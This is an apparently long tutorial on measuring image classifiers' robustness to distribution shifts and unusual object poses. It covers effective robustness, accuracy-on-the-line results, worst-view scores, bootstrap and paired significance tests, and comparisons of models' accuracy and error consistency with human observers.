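With four options, guessing alone scores 25%. Correcting for this lowers B's accuracies from 50% and 41% to 33% and 21%, so its corrected accuracy fell by over a third. The uncorrected scores understate this drop because they include lucky guesses, which are equally likely from any viewpoint. A model that guessed every answer would have a gap of 0 and a retention of 100%.

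If both models are tested with the same number of options, the correction can't change their order on accuracy or on the gap, since it rescales all the scores equally. It can change their order on retention, as it does here. It also helps compare tests with different numbers of options. ResNet-50 got 7.0% of LAION-C's sticker images right with 16 options, which becomes 0.8% after correction.

The formula assumes that a model either answers correctly without guessing or guesses at random among all k options. A model that always rules out two of the four options and guesses between the others scores 50%, which the formula treats as answering a third of the questions without guessing. When the wording of a question gives away part of the answer, accuracy without the image is a better baseline than 1/k.

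A is the better of these two models for unusual views because it gets far more of them right. The other measures are for different questions, such as whether a training method made a model more robust or only more accurate.

### Effective robustness

Neither the gap nor the retention accounts for how much a model of a given accuracy normally loses. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated this normal loss from data. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and used the 78 standard models, which had no special robustness training, as the baseline.

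The method plots each baseline model's accuracy under the shift against its ordinary accuracy and fits a line. The line is straight only after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy x with the logarithm of its odds:

$$\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The fit finds the slope w and intercept b that best predict the baseline models' shifted accuracies. Converting back from log odds gives the predicted accuracy β(x), and effective robustness ρ is whatever the model achieves beyond it:

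$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which means the shift halves a typical model's odds of being right. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. Halving those odds gives 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy under the shift.

| Ordinary accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Gap |
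|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 point |

All three models are exactly on the line, so all have an effective robustness of zero, but their gaps differ greatly. A gap that shrinks as models become more accurate is therefore weak evidence of growing robustness. Relative to this line, model A has an effective robustness of 72 − 81.8 = −9.8 points and model B has 41 − 33.3 = +7.7 points.

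B's positive score doesn't make B useful. A training method can even raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes:

$$\tau = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(\text{with method}) - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(\text{without method})$$

This pattern also appeared on short video sequences, where each model was scored on its worst frame in each sequence. Models trained to resist pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so ordinary training would, on average, have given more correct answers on those videos.

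Most of the methods tested brought little or no effective robustness on unmodified photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped. On ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set, it gave the best of the high-accuracy models 2.1 points of effective robustness, but a network trained on 300 million Google images had −0.23 points.

Controlling for accuracy also changes how well results on one test predict results on another. Among the models outside the baseline, effective robustness to corruptions such as blur had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar control to language models. It measures each model at several points during fine-tuning, removes the part of each OOD score that ordinary performance predicts, and correlates the remainders. The same calculation would show how much of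 the agreement between ImageNet-C and LAION-C comes from general accuracy.

When ordinary accuracy is close to 100%, the prediction is sensitive to small changes in it. If a hard shift divides the odds by 20, an ordinary accuracy of 99% predicts 83.2% under the shift, and 99.5% predicts 90.9%. On a test of 400 ordinary images, those two accuracies differ by only two mistakes, which could change a model's effective robustness by almost eight points. The measure is therefore not very informative for a strong model unless the ordinary test is large or difficult.

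### How straight the line is

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how widely such lines occur, using more than 3,000 trained models. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when every model is exactly on the line. (Their transformation, the probit, has almost the same shape as the logit.)

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation | 0.997 | 1,060 |
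| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects, estimating pose | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On the CIFAR-10 re-creation, changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Even much older methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same line.

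In other cases, accuracy on the original and shifted data did not follow a line. On WILDS's tumor slides, networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each network didn't remove the variation. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. Taori and colleagues found that the trend on ImageNet-A bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select its images. Less accurate models score near chance, while above that point each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so a straight baseline would give meaningless predictions.

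Miller and colleagues suggest a reason for the line in a simplified setting. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points, separated by a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. If the classifier has no information about that direction, and the points have many dimensions, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

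where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. If the spread doubles and the distance stays the same, a classifier at 97.7% (two standard deviations) falls to 84.1% (one), and a classifier at 84.1% falls to 69.1%.

The theory also suggests that the line should fail when somebody picks the shift after studying the models. Models with equal ordinary accuracy can then get very different results, so a baseline fitted on random viewpoints doesn't carry over to viewpoints found by a search like ViewFool's. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can also lift a model above the line.

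Pretraining on ImageNet changed the line for camera traps but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet has more varied camera angles than the wildlife training set, which could help with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are always taken from above. They didn't test this, and other differences between the datasets could also explain both results.

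### Whether a straight line is a bad sign

A model can score well by relying on a spurious correlation, a cue that is associated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn that any animal on grass is a cow. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks meant to test for this reliance can't detect it, and that a straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a sign of this flaw.

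Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of ordinary photographs. A model that uses only the background gets 95% right, and one that uses only the animal's shape gets 85% right on any of these tests. If the backgrounds in a new test still match 90% of the time, the background model scores higher again, 90% to 85%, and higher ordinary accuracy goes with higher shifted accuracy. If they match only 10% of the time, the background model scores lower, 10% to 85%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states the general requirement that the misleading correlation must reverse or become much weaker outside the training distribution. A test that meets this requirement shouldn't show a strong positive linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

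The criticism applies to tests meant to expose reliance on a misleading cue. A viewpoint test may instead be meant to measure how often a model fails on objects seen from above, and it can do that whether or not the models' accuracies fall on a line. But viewpoint can also be a misleading cue, as in Madan and colleagues' smallest training set, where the camera angle alone identified the car. Their results fit this argument, since adding combinations of car and viewpoint to the training set lowered scores on the trained combinations and raised scores on the unseen ones.

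A line fitted to the whole test can also hide subsets where the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets of images on which higher ordinary accuracy predicts lower shifted accuracy, and found some that contained more than half of the shifted test. A search through thousands of images can turn up such a pattern by chance, so anyone who repeats it should find the subset with one group of models and confirm it with another. For changes in viewpoint, an evaluator can avoid most of the search by choosing ranges of camera angles in advance and fitting a separate line to each.

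### Models with different training data

Measuring effective robustness requires an ordinary test set that resembles the models' training data. ImageNet meets this requirement for 78 networks that all learned from it, but not for a comparison of ImageNet classifiers with CLIP, which was trained on different data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, and tested all of them on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC.

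A model scores lower on an ordinary test that differs from its training data. That low score leads to a low prediction of its accuracy on the shifted test, so the model easily exceeds the prediction and appears robust because of the choice of ordinary test.

Shi and colleagues' repair uses two ordinary tests, one for each training source. If a model scores x on one and y on the other, the line becomes a plane:

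$$\text{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

They fitted the plane to models trained on one source, on the other, or on mixtures of both. The fit for ImageNet and LAION used 107 models. A line based on ImageNet accuracy alone poorly predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R's renditions (R² = 0.216), while the plane predicted it very well (R² = 0.982). Averaged over four shifted tests, the LAION models' effective robustness fell from 5.96 points when measured against the line to zero when measured against the plane.

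Part of that improvement is automatic, since an extra variable can only improve a fit to the same models. Models that were not used in the fit provide better evidence. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, the average gap fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though a gap of 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

A value near zero means that two ordinary scores are enough to predict the shifted one. CLIP may still be better at recognizing drawings. If the LAION test set includes drawings, a model's score on it already reflects how well the model recognizes them, so subtracting the plane's prediction removes that ability from the measure. Whether to call the ability robustness depends on whether drawings count as ordinary data for that model.

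The repair also requires complete knowledge of the training data, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, so evaluators can't use it on a model whose developer keeps the data private. They can still report the model's position relative to a named baseline and ordinary test, without claiming that a position above the line comes from greater robustness.

### Harder images or unfamiliar ones

Accuracy can fall on new images because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder in general. The best-known case is ImageNet-V2, a test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by repeating, as closely as they could, the process used to collect ImageNet's test photographs. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the originals.

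To match the difficulty of the two sets, Recht's team showed candidate images to several annotators and asked which ones contained a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who picked it. The team then chose new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed that this matching was statistically biased, because a frequency estimated from a few annotators is noisy.

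Suppose ten annotators judge each image. Each has a 90% chance of picking a clear image and a 60% chance of picking an unclear one. Clear images make up 80% of the old set but only 40% of the new candidates. Because of this difference, among images that exactly eight annotators picked, 86% are clear in the old set but only 52% are clear in the new candidates. The rest are unclear images that more annotators picked than expected. Both groups have the same observed selection frequency, but the average probability that an annotator picks an image is 86% for the old group and 75% for the new one, so the new images are harder on average.

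Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, so most of a widely cited failure to generalize came from how the images were selected. But Taori and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, so the extra difficulty may affect models more than careful human labellers.

Testing models that never trained on the ordinary data is another way to separate the two causes. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and its re-creation, without training them on CIFAR-10. Nothing in the networks' training favored the original images, and their accuracy fell less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the re-creation. This suggests that both causes contributed.

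*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how confusing it is for models and finds that OOD sets contain more of the confusing images, which it considers a major source of the accuracy drop. However, the score comes from the models' own outputs, so an overhead photograph of a bus that confused them would score high whether it was hard or they had just never seen one. An independent measure of difficulty would need another source, such as people's answers or the visible area of the object's identifying parts.

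The same selection bias can affect a viewpoint test. If an evaluator keeps only the objects that a model recognized from the front in a single picture, some will have passed by luck, and accuracy will fall on the next picture whatever the angle. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the objects with one set of upright pictures and measure the ordinary score on another.

### Average, worst view and every view

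Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model is right about object i from view j, and 0 if it is wrong. With N objects and m views of each, three scores are possible:

$$A = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}, \qquad W = \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{ij}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j c_{ij}$$

A is average accuracy. W is accuracy on the worst view. It is a worst-group score, like accuracy on the worst region in the satellite test. V is the share of objects that the model gets right from all m views.

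The all-views score can be far below the average accuracy across views. If a model is right 90% of the time from each of 12 views and its errors are independent, it gets all 12 right for $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of objects. With 24 views it would do so for only 8%, so an all-views score can't be interpreted without the number of views.

Real errors usually cluster on certain objects. If the model always recognizes 90% of the objects and never recognizes the others, V is 90%. With the same average, V could also be zero, because 90% accuracy allows 1.2 errors per object, enough for every object to have at least one. The average barely constrains V, so an evaluator has to compute V from the individual answers. V is the right score when one mistake spoils the result, for example when a robot has to keep track of a cup while moving around it. Adding views lowers V and raises the at-least-one-view score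 of Deitke and colleagues, because each new view is another chance to fail or succeed.

The worst-view score is also biased downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% from each of 12 views and the test has 60 objects, so each view's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 12 measured accuracies will be about 72% on average, although no view is worse than any other. To correct this bias, an evaluator can find the worst view with half of the objects and measure accuracy on it with the other half.

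### Consistency across views

A model can be wrong in a steady way, calling a teapot a helmet from every side, or it can change its answer as the camera moves. Pairwise consistency separates the two cases. If answer a occurs $n_a$ times among the m views of an object, the share of pairs of views with the same answer is

$$C = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a - 1)}{m(m-1)}$$

With nine answers of "teapot" and three of "helmet", C is (72 + 6)/132, or 59%. If all twelve answers are "helmet", C is 100% even though every answer is wrong, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

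When an evaluator has access to a model's internal features, consistency can be measured before the model gives any answer. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, did this for nine vision networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. One of their two datasets has renderings of 8,200 household products, each from 72 directions at 5-degree steps. For a view v with a set of neighbouring views N(v), they defined instability as

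$$\text{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} d(f(v), f(u))$$

where f(v) is the list of numbers the network computes from view v and d is the cosine distance, which is larger the more two such lists differ in direction. A view is unstable if a small camera movement changes the features a lot.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues then divided the unstable views into two clusters. One mostly contained accidental views, in which the camera lines up with the object so that its shape disappears, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on. They called the other OOD. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on each group. For the products, whose categories overlap, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among CLIP's top five.

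| | Stable views | "OOD" views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product renderings (top five) | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| CO3D videos (top answer) | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

The split is valuable because a model shouldn't be expected to name a painting seen edge-on, and pooling the two groups of unstable views would count both against the model. However, "OOD" here means only that a view was unstable and fell into the second cluster. The label isn't based on a search of the training data, and in the CO3D videos this group often included blurred pictures. The views in this group also varied between networks. The average overlap between two networks' sets (shared views divided by all views in either set) was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for "OOD" ones. The low overlap could be because unfamiliarity depends on each network's training, but noisy clustering would also produce it.

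Michalkiewicz and colleagues set each network's threshold at the 97th percentile of its own scores, so about 3% of views are unstable for every network by definition, and the number of unstable views can't be used to rank networks. Low instability also isn't always desirable, because a robot that has to grasp a mug needs features that change when the handle turns. Even very stable features can lead to the wrong name, so accuracy is still the final test.

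### Why 720 images can be worth 133

Suppose a test has 720 images, 12 views of each of 60 objects, and a model gets 80% of the images right. If the images were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/720}$, or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would extend about 3 points either side.

But the images aren't independent. A model that fails on an odd-looking kettle from one side will probably fail on it from the next. If the correlation r between two answers about the same object is 0.4, the effective number of observations is

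$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)r} = \frac{720}{1 + 11 \times 0.4} \approx 133$$

The standard error is now $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/133}$, or 3.5 points, and the interval extends about 7 points on either side. A 4-point difference that seemed reliable could easily be noise.

Adding objects improves the precision of the average much more than rendering more views of the same objects. With 24 views per object, the effective number rises only from 133 to 141, and even unlimited views could not raise it above 60/0.4, or 150. Doubling the number of objects to 120 raises the effective number to 267. Extra views are still useful for locating failures.

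Miller and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicate images in CIFAR-10 experiments by building test sets from a few seed images and many altered copies of each. This increased the scatter in models' OOD scores much more than reducing the variety of the training set in the same way did. They suggest that similar slides from the same hospital may explain part of the scatter in the tumor results.

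Estimating r isn't necessary if the evaluator resamples by object:

1. Draw 60 objects at random from the 60 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 12 answers for each drawn object and compute the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

This method, called a bootstrap, works for average accuracy, the gap, the all-views score and effective robustness. For effective robustness, the fitted line is uncertain too. Taori and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples to show how much their line could vary. Resampling by object accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test objects, but it treats the 12 views as fixed, so it can't support claims about viewpoints that the test left out. With ten or so objects, the intervals also tend to be too narrow.

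### Comparing two models on the same objects

Suppose a second model gets 75% on the same 720 images, with the same correlation of 0.4. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 5 points with an interval of about 10 either side, which is inconclusive. But both models saw the same objects, and an object that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test takes advantage of this by computing the difference $d_i$ between the models' accuracies on each object i:

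$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \text{SE}(\bar d) = \frac{\text{SD}(d_i)}{\sqrt N}$$

If the two models' accuracies per object have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 2.3 points and the interval becomes 5 points plus or minus about 4.5. The same answers are now reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the first model is better.

McNemar's test, a common paired test for classifiers, uses only the images on which the two models disagree. If the first model alone is right on 90 images and the second alone on 54, the statistic is (90 − 54)/√(90 + 54), or 3.0, and the p-value is about 0.003. This p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats the 144 disagreements as independent, when many of them concern the same few objects. The paired calculation by object gives 5/2.3, or about 2.2, and a p-value near 0.03.

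A permutation test by object doesn't assume that the averages follow a bell curve. For each object, a coin flip decides whether to swap the two models' complete sets of 12 answers. The test then recomputes the overall difference and repeats the process thousands of times with new coin flips. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

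Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of a single model's robustness gap if the test includes ordinary and unusual views of every object. The evaluator computes the gap for each object and then averages the gaps, so an object that the model never recognizes contributes a gap of zero instead of adding noise to two separate averages.

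## Comparing models with people

A low score on unusual views can mean that the model is fragile, or that the pictures no longer show enough of the object to identify it. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by showing people the same pictures. If people can name the object, the pictures show enough of it and the error is due to the model. If people fail too, the result is harder to interpret, because a network may still be able to identify the object. For example, a network fine-tuned on LAION-C's distortions often succeeded on images that people could not identify.

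Human accuracy also provides a reference point for a model's score, since 85% is poor if people get 99% but impressive if they get 60%.

### What has to match

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) introduced the model-vs-human benchmark, which has 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people and compared them with the answers of 52 models. Their protocol shows how much an evaluator has to match when comparing models with people.

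- **Choices.** People picked one of 16 basic categories, such as dog or chair. The networks had 1,000 narrower classes, so the team converted their outputs to the same 16. Otherwise a network would have to tell apart breeds of dog while a person only had to answer "dog".
- **Picture.** People saw images of 224 × 224 pixels, the size that the models received.
- **Viewing time.** Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (ms), followed by a noise pattern (a mask) that interrupts further processing in the brain. The networks passed each image through their layers once, and the time limit was meant to make the human task comparable.
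- **Instructions.** People had to answer as accurately as they could and guess when unsure. A chat model that declines to guess will lose points for caution unless it gets the same instruction.
- **Practice.** Everyone first named all 16 categories and then did 320 practice trials on undistorted images. Practice on the distortions themselves would have resembled fine-tuning a model on the test condition.

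The evaluator must also state which human score the model is compared with. In *DistortBench* (2026), where the task is to identify how an image has been distorted, the best model scored 61.9%, which is above the average person's 60.2% but below the 65.7% from a majority vote among people. The vote's 95% interval of 59.4% to 71.5% includes the model's score, so the second difference is uncertain.

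### Unusual poses at three viewing times

Ollikka and Abbas made the most direct comparison of people and models on unusual poses. They built the test with the help of EfficientNet, the network that had done best in the earlier study by Abbas and Deny:

1. They chose 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet classes. Each had a clear upright pose, looked different from different sides, and was recognizable to EfficientNet when upright.
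2. They rendered each object in 180 random orientations, without a background.
3. For each object they kept an upright picture, a rotated picture that EfficientNet got right and a rotated picture that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, which left 147 pictures.
4. They paired the correct name with a wrong one. Where EfficientNet had failed, the wrong name was its mistaken answer. Where it had succeeded, the wrong name was usually its second guess.

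The 24 observers were students in Finland, and each answered 49 questions after a short practice on other objects. Twelve saw each picture for 40 ms and twelve for 150 ms, followed by a mask and then the two names. Nobody saw the same object in two poses, because a person who has just seen a stretcher upright will recognize it more easily on its side. All observers then repeated their questions without a time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

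Ollikka and Abbas gave the same choices to five vision networks and seven VLMs. The table shows their accuracy in percent; guessing would score 50%. SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, was the best of the vision networks. SigLIP is a successor to CLIP.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
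| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| SWAG | 100 | 70.1 |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Rotation made no measurable difference to people who had unlimited time, while the vision networks lost over 30 points on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash came within 1.2 points of people, or about one picture in 96. This gap is too small to rank them, especially since rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the pictures that EfficientNet had failed on. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, which may not be worse than guessing, because the standard error is about 5 points and answers outside the two options counted as wrong.

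People's advantage over the models depends on how long they see each image. At 40 ms, people appeared about as fragile as the vision networks, and at 150 ms they were only a few points ahead of GPT-4o. Ollikka and Abbas think viewing time helps explain why their result differs from that of Geirhos and colleagues, whose best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 image sets. Geirhos and colleagues gave people only 200 ms. They also used different alterations, most of which changed texture or fine detail but left the object's overall structure intact.

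However, the unlimited test changed more than the viewing time. There was no mask, the two names were on the screen from the start, and the observers had already seen each picture once. Ollikka and Abbas expect the earlier glimpse to have had a negligible effect, which is plausible because people found the test so easy. But knowing the names in advance could help a lot, since a person can check whether a puzzling shape might be a stretcher. The rise from 69.8% to 88.4% between 40 and 150 ms is cleaner evidence that more time helps, because only the duration and the people tested differed.

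Researchers have not settled what the brain does with the extra time. It may gather more evidence from a noisy signal, or pass information back and forth between visual areas. Eye movements could help in the unlimited-time test, but they start too late to explain an improvement within the first 150 ms.

### Whether the test was fair to the networks

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the test because a neural network had failed on them. As with ImageNet-A, selecting pictures this way is unfair to models that resemble the one used to select them. Ollikka and Abbas raise this objection and respond by separately analyzing the 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right. People were almost perfect on these, while the five vision networks averaged 80.0% and SWAG scored 82%.

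The reply is a good one, because pictures that EfficientNet recognized should, if anything, be easier than average for other networks, and people still did far better. But the selection exaggerated the gap. On the pictures EfficientNet had failed on, the five networks averaged only 54.2%, barely above guessing. Ollikka and Abbas give 14.5% as EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses, though Abbas and Deny had reported that figure as its drop in accuracy. If EfficientNet had failed on 14.5% of the pictures in the test, the five networks would average about 76% instead of 67.1%.

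The separate analysis doesn't address the wrong options, which also came from EfficientNet. One option for a rotated stretcher was "matchstick", apparently because the stretcher's legs look a little like matches. A network is more likely than a person to make that mistake, so the choice of wrong options may explain some of the human lead, even on the pictures that EfficientNet got right. A fairer test would take some of the wrong options from mistakes that people make at 40 ms (a jellyfish seen from an odd angle can look like a lampshade), or offer many more options.

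Having only two options also makes the task easy. Correcting for guessing lowers 67.1% to 34% but hardly changes 98.9%. People can also often answer by ruling out the wrong name, so the 98.9% shows that they can tell which of two names fits, which is easier than naming the object unprompted. VLMs can do the same, but the vision networks can't, because they score a fixed list of classes without being given the two names.

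The missing background is a smaller concern. It makes the pictures unrealistic, but the upright and rotated pictures are matched, so only the rotation can cause a difference in accuracy between them. The artificial look of the renderings doesn't explain the networks' errors either, since all five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects tilted by up to 10 degrees.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, so the VLM scores don't show how current versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini would do. Newer comparisons with people mostly test other abilities. For example, *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests judgments of how far an object has turned, on which people averaged only 81.8%.

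### Equal scores, different mistakes

The vision networks and the people who had 40 ms scored nearly the same on rotated objects, which might suggest that they recognize objects in a similar way. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed checking this with error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict.

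Suppose the two observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. If their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If the share actually observed is $c_{\text{obs}}$, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to right and wrong answers. If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right, they would be expected to have the same outcome on 68 images by chance alone: both right on 64 and both wrong on 4.

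| Images both get wrong | Images with the same outcome | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 14 | 88 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, but the overlap in mistakes ranges from none to complete. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, κ would be 0.63 if one observer's outcomes were copied from the other's 63% of the time and independent otherwise.

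A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work the same way. Two sorting programs can use different procedures and always produce the same list. A κ near zero is better evidence of a difference, if each observer's errors are systematic. Someone who presses wrong keys at random will have a low κ with everyone, so it makes sense to compare the κ between a model and a person with the κ between two people.

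Kappa also ignores which wrong answer an observer gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If one observer mistakes a cat for a dog and another mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing. This doesn't affect Ollikka and Abbas's test, where only one wrong answer is possible.

Unequal accuracies are a bigger problem. If a person gets 99% right and a model 67%, κ can't exceed 0.04, even if the model fails on every image the person fails on. Computing κ between the vision networks and people with unlimited time would therefore make little sense. Ollikka and Abbas used the 40 ms group, whose accuracy was close to that of the networks. They found that the networks' errors were more consistent with one another's than with people's (p ≈ 0.0004).

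That p-value is too small because the test treats 10 pairs of networks and 20 pairings of a network with a group of people as 30 independent observations, although they all share the same five networks and 96 pictures. Selecting pictures that EfficientNet failed on also makes the other networks fail together more often. Klein and colleagues note that the study gives no confidence intervals for κ. In their simulations, an interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, which implies a width of roughly 0.4 for a single comparison on 96. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

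The larger model-vs-human dataset shows a similar result. On sketches, most of the 52 models made very similar errors regardless of their design, while people's errors followed a different pattern. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark and confirmed that people agree with one another more than models agree with people. The ranking of individual models was much less certain, because every model's uncertainty interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

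Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models fail alike because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training images. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different architecture also trained on ImageNet, but only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on images with the textures of paintings. On silhouettes the two values were close, at 0.71 and 0.67, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

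More accurate models made more human-like errors on five of the 17 image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve, where the best models beat people. One of those twelve contained photographs rotated in the plane of the picture, a much milder test than Ollikka and Abbas's poses.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on the silhouettes, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten human observers, but only four models, all among those 34, matched the average κ between two people, 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The human answers come from earlier experiments in which people saw each silhouette for 200 ms, so the accuracy comparison applies only to people who saw the images that briefly. With 80 test images, the order of the leading models is also uncertain. The study is better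 evidence that a model can be highly accurate without making human-like errors.

A model that makes human-like errors on mildly altered images may not do so on severely altered ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) sorted test conditions by how hard they were for people and found that many of the most human-like models in the easier conditions no longer ranked highly in the harder ones.

### Whether people are the right standard

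The case for a human standard is strongest where people are nearly perfect. Ollikka and Abbas's observers showed that rotated objects can be recognized from the picture alone, so missing information in the pictures can't explain a model's score of 67%. People also expect a system to handle what they find easy. A driver who relies on automated braking will expect it to recognize an overturned truck, because any person would, and may not be ready when it fails.

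When the comparison is meant to inform deployment, the human participants should have as much time as they want. Short exposures are useful for studying how vision works, but a camera system on a road replaces or assists someone who can look twice. A time limit is also harder to justify as fair to the model when the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

The human score is no longer a useful target where models do better than people. Models can exceed it because the correct label of a rendered object comes from the 3D model used to render it, whether or not people can recognize the object. A higher score than people's doesn't establish robustness, because the lead may come from background cues that could disappear in a different setting. This may have happened on LAION-C's sticker images, where parts of the background remained visible.

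An average accuracy above that of people can also hide important failures. If people get 85% of a set of pictures right and a model gets 90%, the model's errors could all be on very hard pictures, or they could include dozens that every person got right. An evaluator can tell which is the case by reporting the model's accuracy on the pictures that nearly everybody recognized without a time limit. This measure uses human performance to show that the answer is visible, without treating human accuracy as the limit.

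Making human-like errors is a separate goal, and often the wrong one. A high κ is useful to a scientist who uses a network as a model of human vision, but a low κ is better when a person will check the model's answers. If the person and the model are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of images. With a κ of 0.5, both will be wrong on 5.5%, and the person will miss more than half of the model's mistakes.

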